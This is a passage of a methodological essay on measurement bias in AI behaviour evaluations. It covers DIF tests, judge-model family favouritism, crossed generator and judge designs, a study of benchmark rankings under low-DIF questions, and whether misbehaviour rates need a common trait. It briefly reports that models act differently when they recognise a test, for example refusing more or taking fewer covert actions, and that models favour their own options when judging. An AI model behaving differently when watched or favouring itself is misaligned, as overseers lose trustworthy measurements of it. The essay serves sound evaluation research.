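In a DIF analysis, related versions of a scenario can make a chance result look convincing. If five independent items each have a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance that all five are falsely flagged is about 3 in 10 million. For five versions of one scenario, that chance could be close to 5%, because whatever makes a few of the sampled models respond oddly to one version will probably affect their responses to the others. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee for independent tests also doesn't apply to these versions.

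The versions also distort the matching score, because a family that responds unusually to one version probably does the same on the other four versions in the total. The researcher can instead add up the results for the five versions (a group of related items called a testlet), test the scenario as one item scored from 0 to 5, and match the models on the other nine scenarios. This gives ten tests instead of 50, which better reflects how much evidence the suite contains.

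### Refusals, lost answers and recognized tests

Even with identical prompts, a score can depend on something other than the intended behavior, such as how often a model refuses. When Gupta and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer, its self-preferential bias fell because it more often recognized the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose the other options more evenly.

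Suppose one model declines 30% of the time and chooses itself in half of the remaining cases, for an overall rate of 35%. Another model never declines and chooses itself 40% of the time. The second model has the higher overall rate, but the first favors itself more often when it chooses. If declining counts as good behavior, the overall rate is the right measure. If the suite is meant to measure biased judgment, the tendency to decline is a second trait, and items likely to prompt refusals will show DIF between model families that differ in it. Researchers should therefore record refusals separately before deciding how to score them.

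The order of the options may also influence the results. Gupta and colleagues did not vary it in their self-preference experiments because they assumed any effect would be the same throughout. That assumption is doubtful when comparing models, because Meyer and colleagues found that position preference varies between models. If the target model tended to choose the first option and its own work often came first, it would look biased toward itself.

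Some runs never receive a score. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), 21 of 1,404 runs (1.5%) failed because a model produced a malformed function call, and the analysis left them out. The failures were concentrated in the smallest of the three models, which would have lost 4.5% of its runs if all 21 were its own. Leaving out failed runs can bias a model's measured rate of a behavior if the failures happen mostly on scenarios that bring out that behavior. Scoring failed runs as good behavior would make weak models look safer on items that require tools.

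A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested refused more and received higher safety scores. A review, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), describes the evidence on behavior as mixed, though some of the experiments it covers found a causal effect. Aranguri and Bloom found that remarking on being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on the safety benchmark FORTRESS, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. The review also covers a study of 37 open-weight models from seven families, in which recognition depended more on instruction tuning than on model size and mostly tracked the benchmark's format.

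Other results suggest that the effect of test awareness depends on the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem manipulated test awareness inside several models and found that the effects on safety-relevant behavior varied in size and direction. When Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in open-weight reasoning models, the effects on the models' answers were at most small. Such differences between models are a plausible source of DIF.

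*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses paired prompts to compare how models respond to different framings of a test. The results suggest that the effect of framing depends on a developer's alignment training. However, the study is explicitly a pilot, with five instruction-tuned models from four families. Three families have only one model each, so a difference between families could be a quirk of a single model.

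Counting how often models mention tests is also a weak basis for comparing model families, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Models can be asked directly, but some questions work better with some models than with others, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) used a separate set of questions for each model. With these questions, a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one 91% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82% of the time for GPT-5.1. Choosing questions separately gives each model a better chance to show what it recognizes, but it also means that the models' scores come from different awareness tests.

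A more direct check is to have people rate how staged each scenario looks, then compare the ratings with the DIF estimates. If the scenarios with the largest DIF in favor of one developer are also the most obviously staged, recognition is a likely cause. Like any comparison within the suite, this check would not detect an effect that is equally strong in every scenario.

### Scoring the transcripts

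Gupta and colleagues compared several judge models with human ratings of 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the raters, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks) of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus and the raters agreed most often on very low and very high scores, which helps when a measure counts scores of 7 or more. The researchers had refined the judge instructions using mistakes made by these two models, so other judges might have done better with instructions developed for them.

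A correlation of 0.86 is good evidence that Opus can tell severe cases from mild ones. But it is based on 40 transcripts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The transcripts cover 12 behaviors, with about three per behavior, which is far too few to check whether Opus judges every developer's models equally accurately.

A judge can also agree closely with human scores overall and still be unfair to one family. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 3, half the transcripts come from each of two families, and the judge matches the human scores exactly except that it adds one point for family B. If the families' human scores have the same average and spread, the judge's scores still correlate with the human scores at 0.99. But every family B transcript that people scored 6 reaches the threshold of 7. If those make up 10% of B's transcripts, B's elicitation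 rate is 10 percentage points too high. An invariance test within the suite would probably miss this, because the judge adds the same point in every scenario.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much judge models favor answers from their own family. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. Each judge was a different model from the one in its family that wrote the answers.

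Measuring whether a judge favors its own family requires holding answer quality constant, by comparing different judges' scores for the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received an average support of 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other judges, where 0.5 means that they won half their comparisons, so they gained 0.076 from having a Qwen judge. Comparing the Qwen judge's scores across families would suggest a much stronger bias of 0.160, because it gave the other families' answers 0.460 on average. Yi's answers also gained 0.076 from their own judge, which gave them 0.497 while the other judges gave them 0.421. Comparing the Yi judge's scores across families would hide this bias, because Yi's answers were weaker and the Yi judge gave the other families' answers a similar score of 0.501.

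Each of the four families gained between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points in this way. The result held after the researchers controlled for human preferences, although their human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Familiarity may partly explain the gains. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to it, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

Other studies suggest that family bias depends on the judge and the task. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favored their own families after an adjustment for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compares a GPT and a Gemini judge and reports no consistent advantage for either family. But on one of the two measures, each judge scored its own family's model 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the other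 judge did, on a scale from 0 to 1. These studies all concern answer quality, and a judge could be biased differently when it scores sycophancy or sabotage.

Using more scenarios does not average out a judge's uneven treatment of the targets. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows this by dividing the variance in scores into parts. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, reliability approaches

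σ²_target / (σ²_target + σ²_target×judge)

The first term in the denominator is the variance due to real differences between targets, and the second is the variance due to judges rating some targets relatively higher than other judges do. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges and 0.80 with the six current ones. When judges compared two answers instead of scoring each alone, disagreement about particular targets almost disappeared and the limit rose to 0.99. In these comparisons, however, an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first.

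Bloom scores each transcript separately, and its published comparison used one judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that with one judge and one set of instructions, no statistic computed from the scores can separate the judge's errors from differences between the responses and between the scoring criteria. A judge that gives the same score every time may be repeating the same error. In the self-preference test, the judge also had information about which model it was scoring, because it had to recognize that model's option.

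The HarmBench audit used two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so an OpenAI model helped score a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. If the judging was generally lenient toward OpenAI's responses, it would have raised OpenAI's estimated trait without causing items to be flagged. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' biases carry over into their scores.

Judges can also fail to return a score. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as its judge, but replaced it with a panel of three models because it refused to judge so often. If a judge is most likely to refuse the worst transcripts, excluding those transcripts will improve the scores of the worst-behaved targets most.

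### Crossing generators, targets and judges

In a normal Bloom run, a researcher often can't tell which step caused a change. When Gupta and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the models running the self-preference test, Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased of four Claude targets, but the order of the other three changed. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical, was only 0.38 across the four effort levels. Agreement was higher when they varied the number of example transcripts (0.66) or conversation length (0.63).

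A crossed design can separate the effects of generating prompts from the effects of judging responses. Several generators each write a fixed set of prompts, every target answers all of them, and every judge scores all the responses. With four generators, 75 prompts from each, 48 targets and four judges, the design requires 14,400 responses and 57,600 judgments. The researcher then looks for the following patterns.

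| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Generator effect | One generator's scenarios bring out more of the behavior in all targets |
| Judge effect | One judge is stricter with all targets |
| Generator × target | One generator's scenarios favor some targets |
| Judge × target | One judge is more lenient with some targets |
| Generator × judge | One judge is stricter about one generator's scenarios, whatever the target |
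| Generator × target × judge | Some targets gain extra from a particular pairing, such as one model writing and judging |
| Item × target family, within one generator | Single scenarios have DIF |

Only patterns that involve the target can change the comparison between families. For example, suppose Claude and GPT models have these elicitation rates:

| | Claude targets | GPT targets |
|---|---|---|
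| Scenarios by Claude | 30% | 45% |
| Scenarios by GPT | 40% | 40% |

Claude's models look 15 percentage points better on one set of scenarios and no different on the other. This generator × target interaction doesn't show which set is fairer, because Claude may write scenarios that favor Claude, or GPT may write scenarios that favor GPT. More generators or a set of human-written scenarios would help, but the researcher would still have to decide which sets to trust.

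Whether the generator and judge appear to interact can depend on the scale. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) reports a test in which Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took turns as generator and judge for one Qwen target. The behavior was present in 99.5% of cases when Gemma did both jobs and in 89.6% when Sonnet did both. Changing the generator from Gemma to Sonnet lowered the rate by 1.8 percentage points with Gemma as the judge and by 6.4 points with Sonnet as the judge. If these rates are treated as simple proportions, the drop in log odds is instead larger with Gemma as the judge (1.5) than with Sonnet (1.0). Rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for change, so the analysis should use log odds or an item response model as well as percentages.

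Crossing judges is easier than crossing generators because new judges can score old transcripts, including adaptive ones. The statistical model must still let a judge's bias differ between targets. *CyclicJudge* (2026), for example, estimates one bias for each judge, which captures general strictness but not a preference for one model family. Crossing rollout models requires new conversations because each model helps create the transcript. *Audit tools of the trade* therefore treats each pair of auditor and target as a single unit in its analysis. This is reasonable for comparing conditions within a pair, but it doesn't separate the auditor's influence from the target's.

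The design can't reveal a bias that all the generators or all the judges share. The best check on the judges is to have humans label enough transcripts from each family. If the difference between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher needs about 140 labeled transcripts per family to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in the judge's average error between two families. Bloom's check used 40 transcripts in total.

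## What items that favor one family do to scores and rankings

Whether DIF changes the ranking of two model families depends on its combined effect across items on the total score, which psychometricians call differential test functioning. A suite with many DIF items can therefore still rank the families correctly, and a suite can misrank them even when no single item shows noticeable DIF.

### How item effects combine

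When the score is a count of positive responses, the combined effect at trait level θ is the sum of the gaps on the individual items:

D(θ) = Σ(P_B(θ) - P_A(θ))

P_A and P_B are the chances that a model at that trait level from family A or family B, respectively, shows the behavior on an item. Dividing D by the number of items gives the gap in the elicitation rate. Wallin and Huang note that the formula holds even if a model's responses to different items are related. If some items count more than others, each item's gap is multiplied by that item's weight.

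Suppose a suite has 100 scenarios, all with a=1 and b=0 in family A. The table shows by how many percentage points family B's elicitation rate would differ from that of equally inclined models in family A.

| Scenarios that differ in family B | θ=-1 | θ=0 | θ=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with b=1 and 20 with b=-1 | +1.6 | 0 | -1.6 |
| 40 with b=0.2 | -1.5 | -2.0 | -1.6 |
| 1 with b=1 | -0.1 | -0.2 | -0.2 |

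In the first row, 40 scenarios have large DIF, but the effects cancel completely at θ=0. They cancel only partly at the other two levels, because a shift in location changes the probability most when θ is close to b. So a suite can favor neither family in the middle of the scale but still favor one at the ends, where very safe or very sycophantic models fall.

In the second row, each of the 40 scenarios has a delta of only 0.47 in absolute value, well within the negligible category. But all of them lower family B's rate, and their combined effect is almost nine times that of the single scenario in the third row, whose delta is 2.35. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) say in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* that items with negligible DIF generally need no further inspection and can stay in the test. That advice is sensible for individual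 items, but it misses small effects that all point the same way. A pool of a few dozen models would also be unlikely to detect them.

Equal scores don't rule out DIF. In the second row's suite, a family B model with θ=0.08 and a family A model with θ=0 both have an elicitation rate of 50%, so the DIF hides a small real difference in the trait.

DIF can also cancel within one item, as it does for the earlier pair of crossing curves. Wallin and Huang describe two summaries of an item. The average signed gap shows whether the item moves a family's average score, and the average absolute gap shows how differently the item works in the two families. For the crossing curves, with equal numbers of models at θ=-1, 0 and 1, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is about 9 percentage points. Both averages depend on how the models are distributed across trait levels, so a researcher should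 weight those levels the same way for every family.

### Rescoring five benchmarks

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether items with DIF affect real rankings. They asked whether two models with nearly equal scores would keep their order if the benchmark contained only items that work similarly across model families.

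Zheng and Yang used published responses to five capability benchmarks. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro test knowledge across many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of reasoning tasks. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande it identifies what a pronoun refers to. The data covered between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, which they sorted by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi. Many accounts, which they call owners, have uploaded models from the same family, so a family here is a base lineage rather than the work of one developer.

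#### The family effect that remains after adjusting for ability

To avoid DIF that arises only because one total covers several abilities, Zheng and Yang described each model's ability with several numbers instead of one. For each question they fitted

ln(P/(1-P)) = η + e + δ

where P is the chance of a correct answer, η is the contribution of the model's abilities to this question, e is the question's easiness and δ is the effect of the model's family. The values of δ for the five families add up to zero on each question. The amount of DIF in a question is the gap between the largest and smallest δ.

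The program found the ability dimensions from patterns in the responses, without using the family labels. The researchers then chose the fewest dimensions that predicted held-out responses about as well as the best-performing number. Their choices ranged from 8 dimensions for WinoGrande to 128 for BBH and MMLU.

With so many dimensions, it is hard to say what δ leaves out. Models built on the same base model tend to respond in similar ways, so some of the "ability" dimensions may describe lineage and absorb part of the DIF. The dimensions may also miss some real abilities, since in five of the ten fits prediction was best at the largest number of dimensions the researchers could try. Zheng and Yang therefore don't claim to have removed every difference in capability.

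#### Choosing questions with one half of the owners

The researchers split the owners into two halves. They chose the questions using one half's models, scored the other half's models on them, and then swapped the halves. If they had used the same models to choose questions and compare rankings, chance quirks of those models would have affected both steps.

To keep the subject mix and difficulty similar, they divided the questions into small groups by subject or task and by difficulty. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of each group with the least DIF and gave those questions more weight to make up for the ones they dropped. For example, if they kept 10 of 20 questions, each counted twice.

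The researchers then looked at pairs of models from different owners and different families whose scores on the full benchmark were at most one percentage point apart. Any shorter test would reverse the order of some of these pairs by chance, so they also drew 1,000 random subtests with the same number of questions from each group and the same weights as the low-DIF test. The excess in the table is the reversal rate with low-DIF questions minus the median rate with random ones.

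| Benchmark | Questions | Near-tied pairs | Reversed with low-DIF questions | Reversed with random questions | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | -0.9 |

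Scoring models on only the low-DIF questions barely changed the overall rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs reversed. But on MMLU-Pro, the order of near-tied models under this scoring was close to random. In the first four benchmarks, scoring on the low-DIF questions reversed a larger share of near-tied pairs than scoring on any of the 1,000 random subtests did (p=0.001).

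WinoGrande shows why the random subtests are necessary. A third of its near-tied pairs reversed, but just as many reversed on random questions. Without that comparison, the reversals would look like strong evidence of DIF. One percentage point on WinoGrande is only about 13 questions, so gaps that small become very unreliable when the test is halved.

The paper focuses on gaps below one point, but on at least some benchmarks, wider gaps do not guarantee a stable order either. Among all cross-family pairs within five points on MMLU-Pro, 23.6% reversed order with low-DIF questions and 4.5% with random ones. On HellaSwag, the figures were 7.4% and 2.2%.

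The pattern also held when Zheng and Yang matched the random subtests on how well the questions separate strong models from weak ones (the excess was 14.2 to 24.0 points in the same four benchmarks). It held under nine changes to the pool of models too, including leaving out each family in turn and removing models whose names suggested merging or distillation. The excess in WinoGrande was significant only when they left out Mistral and Mixtral.

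### How much of this comes from families

The new scoring raised every family's average on at least one benchmark and lowered it on another. For the same Gemma models, the average score rose by 2.0 points on MMLU and fell by 0.5 on HellaSwag. So the results give no reason to think that benchmarks in general favor any one family. But a two-point shift on one benchmark can still reorder many pairs of models with close scores on it.

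Zheng and Yang also compared near-tied models from the same family but different owners. A family effect adds the same δ to both models on every question, so it should not favor either. Yet the order of these pairs also reversed more often than with random questions. The table compares this excess with the cross-family excess, and also shows the cross-family excess under a different method of estimating ability.

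| Benchmark | Cross-family excess | Same-family excess | Cross-family excess, second ability method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 28.6 | 10.5 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 16.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 24.4 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 19.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | -0.9 | -0.8 | 2.7 |

In the four benchmarks with an effect, the same-family excess is about a third to three-fifths of the cross-family excess, so part of the reordering comes from something other than a common family effect. Low-DIF questions may draw on a different mix of skills, or a label such as "Llama" may cover base models that differ from one another. The part specific to cross-family pairs was still 6.7 to 18.0 points and significant in all four benchmarks, although the researchers added this comparison after the main analysis.

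The second ability method makes the family explanation less certain. It fits the abilities directly to the right and wrong answers, while the main method uses a faster approximation. With the second method, the cross-family excess remained significant in the same four benchmarks but fell by more than half on BBH and MMLU, where it is smaller than the same-family excess under the main method. Zheng and Yang did not repeat the same-family comparison with the second method, so we can't tell whether any of the remaining excess on BBH and MMLU is specific to families. There is strong evidence that close rankings depend on the choice of questions, but the evidence that family DIF is the reason is good for MMLU-Pro and weaker elsewhere.

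#### Whether the same items show DIF in other models

The family effects replicated across the two halves of owners. For the typical family, effects correlated between the halves at 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Of the fifth of questions with the most DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Of the questions in the top fifth in both halves, 44% to 73% favored the same family most in each. All of these results were higher than in any of 500 random shuffles.

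This is clear evidence of real patterns, but more than 60% of the questions flagged in one half were not flagged in the other. A researcher who removed the worst fifth of the questions would remove mostly different ones after testing other owners' models. Replication is also easier than it looks, because fine-tuned copies of one base model, which are not independent, can appear in both halves. We can infer little from this result about the next generation of Llama or Qwen.

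WinoGrande's DIF effects replicated about as well as those of the other benchmarks, even though its rankings had no excess reversals. So items can have stable DIF without detectably changing the order of the models, either because the effects cancel or because the test is too short to show the change.

#### Looking for an explanation in the questions

Zheng and Yang then tried to find out what the questions with DIF had in common. From each benchmark they took 50 questions with high DIF in both halves and paired each with a question without high DIF that was about as easy and came from the same subject or task. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 separately labeled all 500 questions, with no indication of which had high DIF. The models marked ten features, such as quantitative reasoning, factual knowledge, wordplay and negation, and rated the amount of reasoning, context and ambiguity.

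None of the ten features met the researchers' criteria for an explanation. The largest difference was in reasoning about space and time, which GPT-5.5 labeled as present 9.6 percentage points less often in the high-DIF questions. GPT-5.4's labels showed a difference of only 0.8 points, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The two models usually agreed, but no person checked their labels, and both come from the same developer.

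The audit also could not detect one likely explanation, a family's relative strength in a whole subject, because each pair of questions came from the same subject or task. Such strengths seem to exist. On the three benchmarks with several subjects or tasks, the researchers picked each family's most extreme subject effects in one half, and 58 of 60 had the same direction in the other half. The audit therefore searched only for finer causes within subjects, and its failure doesn't mean that DIF is unrelated to content.

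### What to do with flagged items

The researcher can revise a flagged item, delete it, keep it with separate parameters for each family, or report the scores with and without it. Wallin and Huang stress that the researcher can't choose between these treatments from the DIF statistic alone. In studies of tests taken by people, the choice affects the item estimates, individual scores and estimated differences between groups.

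#### Revising

Revising an item makes sense when the researcher can identify what is wrong with it. A scenario might depend on a phrase that one developer's models treat as an instruction, or a scoring rule might miss their usual way of refusing. With a generated suite, writing a new version takes almost no effort, but it is a new item, so the researcher has to run it on all the models again.

The ease of rewriting is also a risk. Among 300 scenarios without DIF, 15 false flags are expected. If the generator rewrites those 15 without changing anything important and the researcher tests them on new responses with independent errors, about 14 will pass, and the rewriting will seem to have worked. To see how much the flagged scenarios improved beyond this, the researcher could also rewrite and retest a random set of unflagged ones.

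DIF may also come from a flaw in the statistical model. Wallin and Huang cite work on an international mathematics and science test in which some DIF disappeared when the model allowed asymmetrical item curves. Rewriting those questions to remove that DIF would have meant changing the test because of an error in the analysis.

#### Deleting

Cichrová and colleagues give a reasonable rule for deleting items that also measure a second trait. The researcher should remove such an item if the second trait lies outside the construct the test is meant to measure, but may keep it if the trait is part of that construct. It is hard to tell which case applies, and a study of school tests suggests that the second trait is often part of the construct.

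Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict an item's DIF from its text. They used 42,180 English and mathematics items for grades 3 to 11, with results from 20 US states and territories. They compared eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, or English learners and other students. For each pair, they estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction.

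Item text explained between 4% of the variation in DIF (for Native American and White students) and 32% (for girls and boys). Words associated with DIF favoring girls included "narrator", "summarize", "feelings" and "evidence", while those associated with DIF favoring boys included "growth", "decay", "rounded" and "number". Most of the influential words seemed to reflect minor areas that the test plan included on purpose, such as writing, rather than irrelevant content that should be removed.

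Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score, in which case those boys must do better on the rest of the test. Writing items are a minority, so the total mostly reflects the other items, and the analysis therefore flags the writing items. Deleting them would make the test look fairer, but it would no longer measure writing.

Their explanation fits the words well, but the method shows only correlations. Deleting "summarize" from a question might not reduce its DIF, since the task itself may be responsible. Some influential words, such as "a" and "for", look like noise, but others may point to real flaws. For example, the names John, Karen and Aaron tended to go with DIF in favor of White students. Maeda and Lu also warn that their models learned from carefully reviewed human-written items and may miss bias in items written by AI.

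A generated suite could lose part of its construct in the same way. Suppose that users ask for praise of bad work in 80 of 100 sycophancy scenarios, and the other 20 involve delusions. All models have θ=0 and give in half the time, except that family B's models give in 73% of the time in the delusion scenarios. The full suite gives rates of 50% for family A and 55% for family B. A DIF analysis would tend to flag the delusion scenarios because they are the minority, and deleting them would leave both families at 50%. The score would then no longer measure sycophancy toward delusions, which is the only respect in which the families differ and arguably the more dangerous kind of sycophancy.

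Zheng and Yang also looked for pairs of kept and discarded questions that drew on nearly the same abilities. On MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU, the kept questions with a close match made up less than 0.25% of the scoring weight. This suggests that the low-DIF half of a benchmark measures a somewhat different mix of abilities, but the evidence is weak because close matches are rare when comparing noisy estimates on dozens of dimensions. Zheng and Yang say that their low-DIF questions are not a better measure and are no reason to remove the others.

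Deleting an item is easier to defend when the researcher has found a specific fault that revision can't fix, such as a scenario whose correct scoring is unclear. Even then, the researcher should check whether the remaining items still cover everything in the original description of the behavior.

#### Keeping separate parameters

Under the third option, the item stays in the suite, but the item response model has a different location or discrimination for it in each family. In the delusion example, the location b would be 0 for family A and -1 for family B. Unlike deletion, this option would let the scenarios still help distinguish more sycophantic models from less sycophantic ones within each family.

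However, giving each family its own freely estimated parameters for the delusion scenarios affects the comparison between families in much the same way as deleting those scenarios. The estimated gap between the families' average traits then comes entirely from the praise scenarios and is zero. Treating separate parameters as a correction for unfairness assumes that the difference on delusions is not part of sycophancy.

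The method also needs enough models from each family to estimate the extra parameters, and few developers have released that many. A new developer's first model has no family parameters, so the researcher must either borrow another family's or ignore the model's responses to the flagged scenarios.

#### Reporting both scores

The remaining option is to publish the full-suite score alongside the score without the flagged items. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether those items are faulty, and readers can see whether removing them changes the results. Wallin and Huang similarly recommend reporting the disagreement when defensible assumptions lead to different conclusions, rather than choosing the version that fits best.

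Reporting scores both with and without the flagged scenarios is the best default for a new suite, because DIF flags are unstable and their causes are often unknown. If family B looks more sycophantic in both sets of scores, the conclusion doesn't depend on the flagged scenarios. If the order changes, the researcher should not claim from the suite alone that either family is more sycophantic. The researcher also needs scores from random subsets with the same length and mix of scenarios as the shortened suite, to show how much change to expect from shortening it. Agreement between the scores is still limited evidence, because a shift shared by all the scenarios would affect every version.

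Zheng and Yang's split by owner is difficult to copy for closed models. Different owners can upload fine-tuned versions of Llama, but all Claude models come from Anthropic, so a researcher can't choose scenarios with one owner's Claude models and score another's. The researcher could instead choose the flagged scenarios using some of each developer's models and score the remaining models. Splitting the six Anthropic models in Fonseca Rivera's pool evenly would leave only three in each half. The flags would then depend heavily on which three the researcher used, so it would be worth repeating the analysis for all ten ways of dividing the six.

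## Whether comparing rates of behavior requires a common trait

Deleting or refitting flagged items only makes sense if the score is supposed to measure a trait. An auditor could reply that the suite instead estimates how often a model misbehaves over a stated set of scenarios, in which case invariance would be irrelevant. A factory can compare how often two machines break down without supposing that either has a trait called unreliability, and the auditor could compare two models' misbehavior rates in the same way.

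The objection assumes that a rate over a fixed set of scenarios is well defined for any model, whatever causes the behavior. It also assumes that two rates are comparable if the models faced the same scenarios and scoring, and that such rates are what people want to know.

### What a comparison of rates needs

A rate over a fixed list of scenarios is well defined even if a model misbehaves for a different reason in each one. If model A gave in on 12 of 100 scenarios and model B on 30, B gave in more often, and no DIF test could show otherwise, because any DIF in the models' own behavior is part of the rate.

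When DIF comes from the judge, however, the measured rates include misbehavior that never happened, so even an auditor with no interest in traits needs a judge that is equally accurate for every family.

Scoring and format can change a measured rate a great deal. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks. Scoring refusals by keyword instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In a smaller experiment, removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 19.6 percentage points. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the models did not necessarily become less sycophantic. A model has no single rate of sycophancy unless the researcher specifies the format and scoring as well as the scenarios.

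The assumption that people want this rate is the weakest of the three. Kearns argues that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics, not about any particular mathematics benchmark. Similarly, no user will meet the 100 scenarios in a sycophancy suite. The scenarios matter mainly as a sample of the situations users will meet, so the auditor has to say which situations they sample.

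### How the mix of scenarios decides the ranking

Suppose a suite has two types of scenario, S and T. Model A misbehaves in 40% of the S scenarios and 15% of the T scenarios. Model B misbehaves in 20% and 45%. The overall rates depend on the mix:

| Share of type S | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 32.5% | 27.5% |

All six rates are correct, and the two models are the same in every row, but A looks safer in the first row and B looks safer in the last.

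As in the earlier refusal suite, the mix may reflect only what the generator happened to write. Chance matters too. Suppose a generator writes type S 70% of the time and a suite contains ten independent scenarios. Model A should have the higher rate, but about 15% of such suites would contain five or fewer S scenarios and favor A instead, and another 20% would contain exactly six and produce a tie. (This uses each model's expected rates. Random variation in the responses would cause more reversals.)

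The obvious remedy is to set the mix of scenario types to match real use. If 80% of the relevant situations in records of real conversations are of type T, the weighted rates are 20% for A and 40% for B. This doesn't require a common trait, but it does require data on use and a set of types that captures the differences between the models. If type T combines two kinds of scenario on which A and B differ, the comparison within T also depends on the mix of those two kinds.

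If a single common trait drives the responses, no item has DIF and every item's curve rises with the trait, then the model with the higher θ is more likely to misbehave in every scenario. It therefore has the higher expected rate whatever the mix of scenarios. Models A and B can't fit this description, because A's log odds of misbehaving are 1.0 higher than B's on type S and 1.5 lower on type T.

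However, a ranking can be independent of the mix of item types without a common trait, because one model may have the higher rate on every type for several unrelated reasons. An auditor who finds this pattern can rank the two models for any mix of those types without claiming anything about a trait.

### A trait behind the responses or a sum of them

Psychometricians call a score reflective if a trait causes the responses, and formative if the responses make up the score. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the difference with dominance and socioeconomic status. Being dominant leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders. Socioeconomic status summarizes things like income, education and neighborhood, so a raise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

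If sycophancy is reflective, a single tendency leads models both to praise bad work and to humor delusions. The two behaviors should then rise and fall together across models, and dropping some scenarios should mainly make the measurement less precise. If sycophancy is formative, it is defined by the behaviors that make up the score. These need not correlate, and dropping the delusion scenarios changes what "sycophancy" means. DIF then loses its usual meaning, because there is no underlying trait on which to match the models. The researcher instead has to justify how much weight each behavior gets in the score.

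A good statistical fit can't show which reading is right. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration by Wood, who had people toss coins and scored the tosses as answers to test items. The results fitted the Rasch model perfectly, although no ability produced them. Borsboom and colleagues also note that a factor model with one continuous trait implies the same means and covariances as a model with two types of respondent. So a factor analysis of a sycophancy suite could not show whether models differ by degree or fall into two groups, those that had a certain kind of training and those that did not.

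Borsboom and colleagues object to avoiding this choice by defining the trait as nothing more than the score, because every set of items would then define its own trait. Bloom writes new scenarios on each run by default, so under that definition each sycophancy run would measure a different trait, and it would make no sense to ask whether two suites agree about a model's sycophancy. Borsboom and colleagues add that estimating a position on a trait only makes sense if there is a true position that the estimate could miss.

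This is a strong argument against fitting an item response model while denying that the trait exists. It is much weaker against an auditor who only wants a rate. A rate from 100 scenarios can also be wrong, because it may differ from the rate over all the scenarios the generator could have written.

Kearns's thesis gives some evidence that treating scores as effects of underlying capabilities helps. One of its statistical models treats benchmark results this way, with added measurement error, while another summarizes them as weighted sums. The first predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately. But the two also account for the size of the AI models differently, so the advantage may not come from treating scores as effects.

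### Borsboom's account of validity and its critics

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, use this causal reading to define validity. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A sycophancy suite would be valid only if models differ in sycophancy and those differences cause the differences in their scores. Passing an invariance test would not be enough to make the suite valid, because scores generated by coin tosses could also pass.

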